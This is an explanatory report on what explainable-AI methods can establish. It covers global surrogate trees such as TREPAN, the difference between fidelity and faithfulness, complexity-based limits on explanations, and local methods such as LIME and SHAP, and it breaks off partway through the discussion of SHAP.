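# What Explainable AI Methods Can and Cannot Establish: Approximating Models and Translating Them into Human Concepts

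## What explainable AI methods are asked to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for making models understandable to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), dates the field's rapid growth to about 2017. By then, neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers were in use in medicine, finance and transport, and the people who relied on their outputs often could not tell how the networks produced them.

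### A model and its formula

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, write this as M: X → Y, where X is the set of all possible inputs and Y the set of all possible outputs. A language model takes text and returns a next word. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, build an analysis of the whole field around a simpler model, a spam filter S that takes an email and labels it "spam" or "no spam".

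Developers train S rather than write it by hand. They collect training data, which consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an email and yᵢ is its correct label. They then choose a type of function, such as a linear function, a decision tree or a neural network. This leaves some values, called parameters, unset. A learning algorithm searches for the parameter values that produce the fewest errors on the training data. If the training emails resemble those that arrive later, S will do well on the later ones too. Its accuracy is the fraction of emails it labels correctly.

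Suppose the developers choose a linear function of two attributes, an attribute being any part or property of the input. Training might then produce

score = 2m + u − 2.5,

where m is 1 if the email contains the word "money" and 0 if it does not, u is 1 if the sender is unknown to the recipient and 0 otherwise, and S returns "spam" whenever the score is above zero. Anyone who can add will see that an email needs both attributes to count as spam. For a filter like this the formula is the explanation.

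Larger models have formulas too, and some are public. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. These are the trillion learned parameters that determine what the model computes. A person reading one per second without sleeping would need more than 31,000 years to finish, and would then have only a list of numbers.

A short formula can be as opaque as a large model. Suppose S first turns each email into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text, and then uses only the embedding's first principal component. That component is a weighted sum of the numbers, with the weights chosen so that its value varies as much as possible across emails. The rule "spam if the component exceeds 0.7" fits on one line, but a user cannot compare it with anything they know about spam.

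### What the methods return

One response is to build models that people can understand from the start. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such models where they are feasible, but point out that no such design is known for large language models. That leaves post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces an account of a model after training.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by what they return. A surrogate model is a simpler function, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to reproduce a more complex model's outputs, either everywhere or near one input. An attribution is a set of scores that divides credit for one output among the input's attributes, so "money" might receive most of the credit for a spam label and the greeting almost none. A counterfactual is a slightly altered input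 that gets a different output, such as a spam email that is labeled "no spam" once two words are removed. Concept methods connect a network's activations, the values of its internal units for a given input, with things people already have words for, such as an urgent tone. Other explanations are ordinary prose that a language model writes alongside an output or after it.

Fidelity and faithfulness are two easily confused standards for judging explanations. Fidelity is how often a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the model it stands for, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake the model makes. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to describe the computation the model performs. Two filters can give every email the same label through different calculations, so matching outputs do not establish faithfulness. The literature uses both terms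 loosely. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an explanation as "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near one input, which concerns only outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues, conversely, use "fidelity" for agreement with the model's true reasoning.

### From "explainable" to "trusted"

Much of the demand for these methods comes from the hope that they will create trust. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote the definition behind the XAI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which says the techniques should let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Ribeiro and colleagues included the word "trust" in their paper's title and reasoned that people will not use a model they do not trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with an explanation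 method, and 20 named greater trust as a goal.

Renftle and colleagues see a common pattern of reasoning behind such hopes that authors seldom spell out. In this reasoning, a model lacks a property such as interpretability, explainability or comprehensibility. An XAI method supplies that property by providing an explanation, which is then supposed to achieve the goal.

There are more steps between explainability and trust than there first seem to be. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model is explainable to the loan officer, so the officer can explain its output. The officer then offers this explanation to the applicant as a justification for the decision. The applicant accepts the justification, and this acceptance is meant to lead to trust.

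The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the applicant will accept the decision. An explanation of how a model reached an output need not convince anyone that the decision was right. An applicant might understand that a postcode lowered the score and object to the decision for that reason. People can also come to trust a technical system without an explanation, because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever stands behind it. On this analysis, explainability may be neither sufficient nor necessary for trust.

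Researchers do not agree on what "explainable" means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a particular audience. They concede that it is hard to measure objectively whether something has become clear to someone. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11 per cent formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve.

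Other researchers have treated the link between explainability and trust as a hypothesis that needs testing. Kästner and colleagues named it the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey, describes the empirical results as mixed. One possible reason is that a good explanation can expose a fault and give people grounds for distrust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a positive but moderate correlation.

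Renftle and colleagues set aside the goal of trust for a more modest one. They reason that people want an explanation of a model when they have a question about it, so they ask which questions existing methods can answer.

### Seven questions about a spam filter

The user in their thought experiment is Alice, a curious person with no special training, who sees that S has labelled an email, M, as spam. She might reasonably ask any of the following:

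1. Why does S classify M as spam?
2. How does S distinguish spam from no spam?
3. What distinguishes spam from no spam?
4. How does S work?
5. Does S work like another filter, S*, that Alice has used before?
6. Why does S's label for M differ from Alice's own opinion that M is not spam?
7. What distinguishes spam emails from normal emails?

This list comes from thinking the case through rather than from a survey of users, and it is not presented as exhaustive. Several of the questions sound alike, but the argument depends on distinguishing them.

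The question of what distinguishes spam from normal emails is about the world, and the right answer doesn't depend on S. If people share a definition of spam, that definition answers the question. If they have no definition but agree about individual emails, an accurate model might help them formulate one. If they disagree about the emails themselves, there is no universal rule to find. XAI methods explain models rather than the phenomena the models deal with, so this question is outside their scope.

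The next two questions are why S classifies M as spam and how S works. Renftle and colleagues take both to be about origins. S labels M as spam because developers gathered certain emails, chose a type of function and ran an algorithm that set its parameters, and each of those choices affects which mistakes S makes. A full account of how S works would also have to describe the learning procedure, in mathematics or pseudo-code. XAI methods do not cover this history. A researcher can compute an attribution for M from the trained filter alone, without knowing how it was made. On their reading, XAI therefore answers neither question, although many readers would expect an explanation method to answer at least the first.

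The comparison with the older filter S* fails for a different reason. A single email on which the two filters disagree proves that they work differently, but proving that they work alike is nearly impossible unless both formulas are open and have the same form and parameters. Even filters that agree on a thousand emails may disagree on the next one. XAI research mostly concerns models with a great many parameters, and two such models with separate histories will almost never be the same function, so the answer to whether they work alike is "no" before anyone runs an explanation method. The same applies to Alice's disagreement with S. Her own habit of sorting mail is, in effect, another function, and there is no reason to expect it to match a complicated filter. She may not even be able to put that habit into words, in which case nobody can make the comparison.

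The remaining questions are what distinguishes spam from no spam, and how S distinguishes them. The first can be read as a question about the labels in the training data, namely which functions separate the emails marked "spam" from the rest. Alice can only use functions that are simple and refer to things she understands. There may be infinitely many of these, so the most she can hope for is a small and varied selection. Developers can get one by training simple models directly on the data, a practice older than XAI. They can also derive simple functions from a complex model such as S, which amounts to answering the second question.

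The remaining question, stated generally, is how to represent a model as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes. Renftle and colleagues hold that almost all existing XAI methods help answer it. They define surrogates broadly enough to include attributions and counterfactuals, which they regard as approximations of a model near a single input. Vlases and Morrison, by contrast, treat the techniques as answers to structurally different questions.

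### Technical and interpreted attributes

The surviving question depends on a distinction between two kinds of attribute. An interpreted attribute is a property of an input that users can understand and name to one another, such as the sender's domain, the number of words, or the presence of the word "money". A technical attribute is a quantity the model uses that means nothing to users, such as one coordinate of an embedding or the principal component described above. Users need a shared name for an attribute as well as an understanding of it, because two people with no common term for it cannot discuss a filter that relies on it. Understanding an attribute in this sense only requires knowing some language, so a person can know what "word count" means without knowing anything about S.

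Whether an attribute is understandable depends on the user. A system administrator can draw conclusions from the IP address in an email's header, which identifies a machine on the network, but a layperson sees only a string of digits. Some image methods divide a picture into superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels that look alike. A pathologist examining a tissue sample might be able to say what such a patch is, while someone who works on self-driving cars would rather know about the lighting, which objects are present and where they are. Renftle and colleagues adopt a generous rule, under which an attribute counts as interpreted if a user can understand it in some context.

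Ribeiro and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2016, noting that a text classifier may run on word embeddings while its explanation refers to the presence or absence of words. They also said that readability depends on the audience. A specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted words.

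### Approximation and translation

Representing a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes requires simplifying the model and putting it into terms that people know. Renftle and colleagues treat these as separate challenges.

The approximation challenge is to find a simpler function that behaves like the model. In the most basic procedure, a researcher feeds S a large number of emails, records the labels it returns, and trains a simple model on those labels instead of the true ones. Simpler surrogates tend to have lower fidelity, so someone has to choose how to balance the two, and the right balance differs from user to user. There is also no common scale for simplicity. One can count the steps a computer needs to get from input to output or, for a decision tree, measure the longest path from the root to a leaf, but path length can't be used to compare a tree with a linear function.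 There may be no simple function that describes S well, or several quite different ones may describe it equally well.

The translation challenge is to link the model's technical attributes to interpreted ones. These include the numbers that go into the model as well as the intermediate results it computes on the way to an output. How hard this is varies, and the spam filter can illustrate the whole range:

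- Translation is trivial if S receives each email as a single bit, which is 1 exactly when the email contains the word "money".
- It is difficult if S relies on the first principal component of an embedding and that component correlates strongly with the presence of "money". A translation exists, but nobody knows it until someone goes looking.
- It is impossible if the component correlates with no term that people use to describe emails. S may still filter perfectly well, and there would be no way to tell Alice in words she knows what it relies on.

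Often both challenges arise at once. An image classifier starts from the colour values of pixels, and any function from pixels to "dog" or "bicycle" will be either complicated or inaccurate. People describe pictures by shapes and objects, so an explanation for them can leave out any part of the model that only recovers shapes from pixels. Renftle and colleagues would therefore translate first and approximate afterwards. They considered this combination an open problem.

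In 2022 they also judged that translation had received less attention than approximation. Research has since moved towards translation. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted from 2023 and 2024, 31 per cent dealt with concept-based explanations, compared with 18 per cent for attributions and saliency maps (attributions drawn over an image). However, about 71 per cent of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the same group's survey reported using attributions.

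## Fitting a simple model to a whole complex one

The most direct way to approximate a complex model is to build a global surrogate, a simpler model that covers all of the original's inputs. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe the task with two sets of functions: complex models, such as neural networks, and models that people can read, such as all decision trees of depth three. Given a complex model, a researcher searches the readable set for the function whose outputs differ least from that model's outputs.

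### From queries to a tree

A decision tree applies one test to an input at each node, and the results determine a path to a leaf, which holds the output. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. To fit either one to the spam filter S, a researcher records S's labels for many emails and trains the simple model to reproduce them. The emails need no true labels, so the researcher can make up some of the emails. The researcher also limits the simple model's size, for example to 15 tests for a tree. To measure fidelity, the researcher runs S and the simple model on new emails and counts how often their labels agree.

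The test emails have to be new, because the tree can pick up chance patterns in the emails used to fit it. Even with new emails, the measured agreement is only an estimate. If S and the tree agree on 950 of 1,000 new emails, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. If they agree on all 1,000, they may still disagree on as many as three in every thousand emails overall.

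In ordinary tree learning, each question divides the examples between its branches, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. Querying S removes this weakness because S can label as many new emails as the researcher can generate.

In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN on this idea. TREPAN starts from a single leaf and keeps expanding the node n with the highest value of

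reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. Before choosing a question for a node, it generates artificial inputs that fit every answer on the path so far, and has the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples. Its questions can also take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which the paper calls an m-of-n split.

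Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on networks for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | Extracted tree's fidelity |
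|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Training a network first would therefore have been useful even to someone who only wanted a good small tree.

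TREPAN's artificial inputs can be unrealistic because the algorithm draws each attribute separately. For emails, it could pair a Portuguese greeting with a Finnish signature. This does not inflate the fidelity figures, which come from real test examples, but the tree may use some of its 15 questions on inputs that never occur.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, sample more realistically by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from it. This preserves some of the ways attributes vary together. They compared their trees with those of CART, another standard algorithm, on twelve pairings of a task and a model, and theirs had higher fidelity every time, though by varying margins. For classification they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises both missed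 cases and false alarms. When approximating a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees) on prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.900 against CART's 0.818. For a neural network on breast cancer data, the scores were only 0.956 against 0.949.

The paper's main example is a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 attributes of a patient's record. The forest's own F₁ score on the patients' actual outcomes was 0.24, so a surrogate that matched it perfectly would predict diabetes equally poorly.

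Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. More samples therefore reduce sampling error, but the proof does not limit how much that ideal tree may differ from the forest. To see how much the trees varied in practice, they extracted ten from the diabetes forest and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, an average of 52 per cent of the questions matched between two trees. With 20,000 samples, 67 per cent matched, compared with 25 per cent for an older method. About a third of the questions still changed from run to run although the forest stayed the same, so a single question in one of these trees is weak evidence about the forest.

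For the same reason, the paper's claim that a good approximation "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model" is too strong. The forest takes a vote among many trees, while the surrogate follows a single path through one tree. Even if their outputs agree, this establishes only the surrogate's fidelity, not its faithfulness to the forest's computation.

Language models can now do the fitting themselves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a test in which a language model and an analyst each built surrogates for 32 models that predict patients' risks. The language model took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls per run. In log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a predicted risk p, its surrogates were off by 0.126 on average and the analyst's by 0.186. Near a risk of 50 per cent, those errors amount to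 about three and five percentage points. The language model's surrogate was closer for 29 of the 32 models. It did worst on neural networks, with an average error of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest. They call these results "faithfulness", but they compared only outputs, so the figures measure fidelity.

### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves open

A surrogate with high fidelity to an accurate model is not necessarily as accurate as the model. On a task with two labels, a surrogate with fidelity f disagrees with the model on a share 1 − f of the inputs. Exactly one of them is right on each of those inputs, because there are only two labels.

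In the worst case, every disagreement falls on an input that the model gets right. The surrogate then loses all of those and its accuracy is a + f − 1. In the best case, as many disagreements as possible fall on the model's mistakes, which the surrogate corrects, and its accuracy is 1 − |a − f|. So, whenever a + f is at least 1,

a + f − 1 ≤ surrogate's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − f|.

Suppose S labels 96 per cent of 10,000 emails correctly and the surrogate has 95 per cent fidelity. S then makes 400 mistakes, and the surrogate disagrees with S on 500 emails. If S labels all 500 of those correctly, the surrogate makes 900 mistakes and its accuracy is 91 per cent. If 400 of them are S's mistakes and the other 100 are emails S labels correctly, the surrogate makes 100 mistakes and its accuracy is 99 per cent. The accuracy of S and the fidelity of the surrogate do not determine where in this range the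 surrogate's accuracy lies.

In TREPAN's results for promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the sequences. The three percentages in the table imply that the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7 per cent of all sequences, while the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7 per cent. The tree agreed with the truth more often than with the network it was meant to describe, so a surrogate can be accurate and still describe its model poorly.

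An overall percentage also doesn't show where the two models disagree. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 emails come from senders abroad, and S marks them all as spam while the surrogate marks none. If the two agree on all other mail, fidelity is still 95 per cent. A reader of the surrogate would conclude that the sender's country doesn't affect the filter's decisions, even though it decides the outcome for every foreign sender. Fidelity within that group is zero, but a researcher would discover this only by thinking to check that group.

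Unequal label frequencies cause a similar problem. If S marks only 5 per cent of emails as spam, a surrogate that labels every email "not spam" has 95 per cent fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a remedy by Moradi and Samwald (2021), who calculate fidelity separately for each label. This surrogate would then score 100 per cent on "not spam" and zero on "spam".

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) builds this into its definition. For a model f and a surrogate g that both return probabilities, it measures the average squared difference

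D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution. That distribution need not be the one used for fitting, and a change in it can change the result without any change to f or g. A tree that matches S on last year's mail may fail on a new type of fraud. It may also fail where a model behaves differently in different regions, since a global surrogate can average these differences away, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns. That paper advises researchers to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Others give up on a single surrogate for the whole model and fit one near each input of interest.

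### How to measure simplicity

A larger tree can usually copy a model more closely, but is harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* treats the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the best surrogate g is the one that minimises

disagreement(g) + λ × complexity(g).

λ sets how much extra disagreement the researcher will accept for a simpler surrogate. Suppose a tree with 5 leaves disagrees with S on 8 per cent of emails and a tree with 40 leaves disagrees on 3 per cent. If λ is 0.001 per leaf, the totals are 0.085 and 0.070, so the researcher chooses the larger tree. If λ is 0.002, they are 0.090 and 0.110, so the researcher chooses the smaller one. Data about S cannot determine λ, because it depends on how much complexity a reader will accept.

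Most algorithms, TREPAN included, add one question at a time and never revise earlier ones, so they can miss the best tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests using exact solvers, which search all trees within a size limit. These solvers already exist for training trees on data, so a researcher only has to replace the true labels with the model's outputs.

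Researchers have measured a model's simplicity by the depth of a tree, the number of rules, the number of attributes with non-zero weight, and the number of concepts involved. These measures can conflict. When Craven and Shavlik compared trees from TREPAN and C4.5 on the heart disease task, TREPAN's were simpler by number of questions, with an average of 11.8 against 17.5. But TREPAN's questions can combine several conditions, and its trees were more complex by number of conditions, with 20.8 against 17.5. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees were simpler by both measures, with 10 questions and 36 conditions against 155 of each for C4.5.

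The type of model can matter even more than its size. For example, the rule "spam if the email contains at least 10 of these 20 words" fits in one sentence, and TREPAN could express it as a single test with 20 conditions. A tree that tests one word at a time would need 352,716 leaves to express the same rule exactly. A researcher who had only such trees might conclude that the filter was too complicated to understand.

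This also explains why perfect fidelity is sometimes possible but of little use. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest is exactly equivalent to some single tree, and that an algorithm can find the smallest such tree. That tree may still be far too large to read. They also proved that even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

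Even a short decision tree can mislead people about what mattered for an output. Suppose a surrogate tree marks an email as spam if the sender is unknown or the text contains "money", and it checks the sender first. An email from a known sender that contains "money" follows the path "sender known, contains 'money', spam", which makes the known sender look like part of the reason, although the word alone is enough. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) cites evidence that the explanations people read off supposedly interpretable models, including decision trees, can contain arbitrarily many such superfluous conditions. He concludes that these models need explaining too.

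### Kolmogorov complexity and the complexity gap

A measure of simplicity that applied to trees, rule lists and even types of model not yet invented would let us ask what any surrogate must lose. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(g), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function g. A function that looks up its outputs in a table of a million coin tosses has a complexity of around a million bits, because the table has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. If the table instead alternates between 0 and 1, a line of code can replace it.

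The choice of programming language makes little difference to K, since a program of fixed length can translate from one language to another. But no general procedure can compute K. A researcher who finds a short program knows that K is at most the length of that program, but usually cannot rule out a shorter one. A short program may also be hard to understand. The rule from the previous section that compares the first principal component of an embedding with 0.7 is only one line long, but Alice learns nothing from it. Low complexity is therefore at best one requirement for a readable explanation.

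Rao treats an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g that approximates it, and proves what he calls the complexity gap theorem:

if K(g) < K(f) − c for a fixed constant c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

Suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So K(f) could be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The proof is sound even without the constant.

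However, the conclusion guarantees a disagreement on only one input. A spam filter labels every possible string of characters, and the disagreement may be on a string that nobody will ever send. Rao also derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the largest difference between f and g on any input. If two different labels count as a distance of 1, every imperfect surrogate for S has a worst-case error of 1, whether it differs from S on one email or all of them. If the model returns a real number instead of a label, the bound is zero, because two different real numbers can be arbitrarily close.

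Fidelity corresponds to average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs. Rao claims that average error must also be above zero for any function simpler than f, but the proof fails when some inputs never occur. For that case, Rao introduces a function f′ that equals f on the inputs that do occur and follows some simple rule on the rest. He shows that f′ would be simpler than f and takes this to be a contradiction. But f′ and f are different functions, so one can be simpler than the other. Reconstructing f from f′ would require adding the outputs of f on the inputs that never occur, and these may take up all the bits that f′ saved.

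As a counterexample, suppose a spam filter represents each email by 20 yes-or-no attributes, which gives 1,048,576 possible inputs, and that the first attribute is "no" for every email anyone ever sends. When the first attribute is "no", the filter marks an email as spam exactly if it contains "money". When it is "yes", the filter looks up the label in a table of 524,288 labels chosen by coin toss. The filter is therefore around half a million bits complex, but the surrogate "spam if it contains 'money'" matches it on every email that occurs, so the surrogate's average error is zero. If emails with a "yes" for the first attribute turned up once in a million, the average error would be above zero but no more than one in a million.

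Rao does have a result about average error for random functions. If a function assigns a random label to each of 2ⁿ inputs, then almost certainly every much simpler function disagrees with it on at least a quarter of them. He states this for explanations up to nearly the length of the full table of 2ⁿ labels, but that cannot be right, because a program that stores 60 per cent of the table and guesses the rest would disagree on only about 20 per cent of the inputs. The proof does hold for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. A trained filter is not a random function, though. If it does well on new emails, it has picked up some regularity in them, which a simple surrogate may also be able to use.

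For models whose outputs change gradually, Rao estimates what length of explanation would be enough. One way to write the explanation is to divide the input space into small cells and list one output for each. If every attribute runs from 0 to 1, the output changes no faster than the input, and the explanation may be off by 0.1, then 64 cells are enough for two attributes, while ten attributes take about 1.1 trillion. An explanation written another way might be shorter. Rao also finds that the number of cells depends on the dimension of the data that occur. If a model has 1,000 attributes but real inputs stay near a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows as it would for ten attributes. This result is more encouraging than the gap theorem, and it again depends on which inputs occur.

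### Rao's argument about regulation

Rao uses the gap theorem to argue that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Lawmakers would have to limit model complexity, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The proof assumes that people can understand functions only up to some complexity. Any explanation below that limit must then differ from a sufficiently complex model on some input. Rao adds that for complex enough models the difference will exceed whatever counts as negligible, but his bound does not support this claim. The bound equals the smallest distance between two different outputs, which does not grow with the model's complexity.

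The argument rules out a law that demands short explanations that are correct for every possible input, whatever the model, but not one that allows an explanation to be wrong in one actual case per thousand. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, may contain a contradiction. But by his own account the article requires "sufficient transparency", and a system can be transparent enough for its users without a flawless copy of its behaviour. His practical recommendation is still sound: rules should specify what type of explanation is acceptable and how much error it may contain. They would also need to specify the inputs on which to measure the error.

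### An inequality for complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider how hard the task is and how well the AI performs it, both of which Rao leaves out. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They call an explanation "completely faithful" if it is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output to any precision. This definition concerns outputs, so it matches what this report calls perfect fidelity, although they note that one could count a model's internal values as part of its output.

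Their inequality, with lengths in bits, is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here x is an input, y is an output and Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gives to y. If y is the right answer, a good AI gives it a high probability, so the first term is small. The explanation e describes the AI's behaviour on x, |e| is the explanation's length in characters, and L is the maximum number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. The constant c does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

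The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Since e is complete, a computer can use it to work out the probability of every possible output. It can then assign shorter codes to more likely outputs, so that the code for y is about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits long. The explanation and this code together are enough to produce y, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that produces it. The logarithm on the left accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

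Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is a particular list of 70,000 random digits, and an AI always gives it. The first term is then zero, because the AI assigns the answer a probability of 1. The list has a complexity of about 233,000 bits, so a complete explanation of the AI's behaviour on this prompt has to be around 33,000 characters long, give or take the constant, and in effect has to contain the list.

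S outputs a single bit. A program that prints "spam" is a few characters long whatever the email contains, so C(y | x) is at most a small constant, and the inequality holds even if the explanation is almost empty. Much the same is true of a classifier with 1,000 labels, since ten bits are enough to identify one label. The theorem therefore puts hardly any constraint on explanations of a spam filter, a loan model or a diagnostic test.

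The definition of a complete explanation also allows some uninformative ones. "S marks email M as spam with probability 1" describes S's behaviour on M completely, but Alice already knew that. She wants to know how S sorts emails in general. Suzuki and Wang extend their result to such global explanations by observing that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. For S, this minimum length is still tiny. One could get a stronger limit by treating thousands of emails as a single input and their labels as a single output. The labels might then be complex enough to require a long explanation, but only if no short rule reproduces them.

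The limit is also weaker than it looks for chatbots. A program can always produce a text y by storing and printing it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than the AI's longest answer. A 500-word answer takes about two minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang cite. The limit could be stricter for image generators, whose outputs can run to millions of bits.

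Nobody can read all the parameters of a large model, but a complete explanation of the model might still be shorter than its parameters. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real task. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are complex, and their evidence is that no system did them well before large language models.

### Approximate explanations

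Rao sets out to study approximate explanations, but his gap theorem shows only that no simpler function can match a model on every possible input. Suzuki and Wang's inequality limits how short a complete description of an AI's behaviour can be when the AI's outputs are long and complex. They treat only complete explanations and leave partial ones to future work. They recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

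An appendix to their paper shows why the step from exact to approximate is so large. They considered measuring a task's difficulty by the complexity of the whole probability distribution behind it, but prove that this would not work. For any level of complexity, they construct a task at least that complex on which a model with a short, complete explanation performs almost as well as possible. They shift a tiny amount of probability between two outputs, one of which takes a very long program to describe. This adds complexity but has almost no effect on performance, just as the table of coin tosses in the spam example has no effect on fidelity.

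No theorem in either paper gives the minimum length of a surrogate that agrees with a trained filter on 95 per cent of real emails, so researchers have to find out by fitting one. TREPAN's trees of at most 15 questions agreed with their networks on between 86 and 96 per cent of test examples, which proves that surrogates of that size and fidelity exist for those networks. A failed search is less informative, because the model may have no simple approximation or the algorithm may have missed it. An exact solver can determine whether any tree of a given size agrees closely enough with the model on a given set of inputs. Even if none does, a one-line rule of another type, such as "at least 10 of these 20 words", might.

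## Explaining one prediction with a local approximation

A model may behave simply around a single input even if no readable surrogate can match it everywhere. The spam filter S might combine hundreds of words in complicated ways, while its classification of email M depends on only three of them. Local methods take one input and its output and return either an attribution or a counterfactual.

### LIME

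Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. Suppose S returns a probability of spam rather than a label. To explain its output for M, a researcher

1. describes M by yes-or-no attributes, one for each word it contains;
2. makes several thousand variants of M by deleting random sets of words, and records S's output for each;
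3. gives each variant z the weight π(z) = exp(−D(M, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as z gets further from M;
4. picks at most K words and fits the linear function g of those words that minimises Σ π(z) (S(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. If "money" has a coefficient of 0.4, deleting the word lowers g's output by 0.4 and, if g fits well, lowers S's output by about as much.

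The researcher has to choose D, σ and K, and S does not determine any of them. With a large σ, the fit depends heavily on variants with only a few words left, which nobody would send. The researcher also decides what it means to remove something. For images, LIME greys out superpixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint isn't located in any patch. They also acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no linear function that fits. They suggest measuring the fit on the variants and reporting this local fidelity to the user.

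### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. The attributes are the team and the output is what they win. Let v(A) be the model's output when only the attributes in the set A are present, and n the number of attributes. The score of attribute i is

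φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ],

where the sum runs over all sets A that leave out i, and |A| is the number of attributes in A. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the attributes in A come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output from adding i, taken over every order in which one could add the attributes.

Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores and the starting value v(∅) must add up to the model's output. An attribute missing from the input must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that an attribute contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

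The proof doesn't specify v. Most models can't process an input with missing attributes, so those attributes need substitute values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common choices: values from a fixed reference input, values drawn from the data regardless of which attributes are present (the marginal version), or values drawn only from inputs that share the present attributes (the conditional version).

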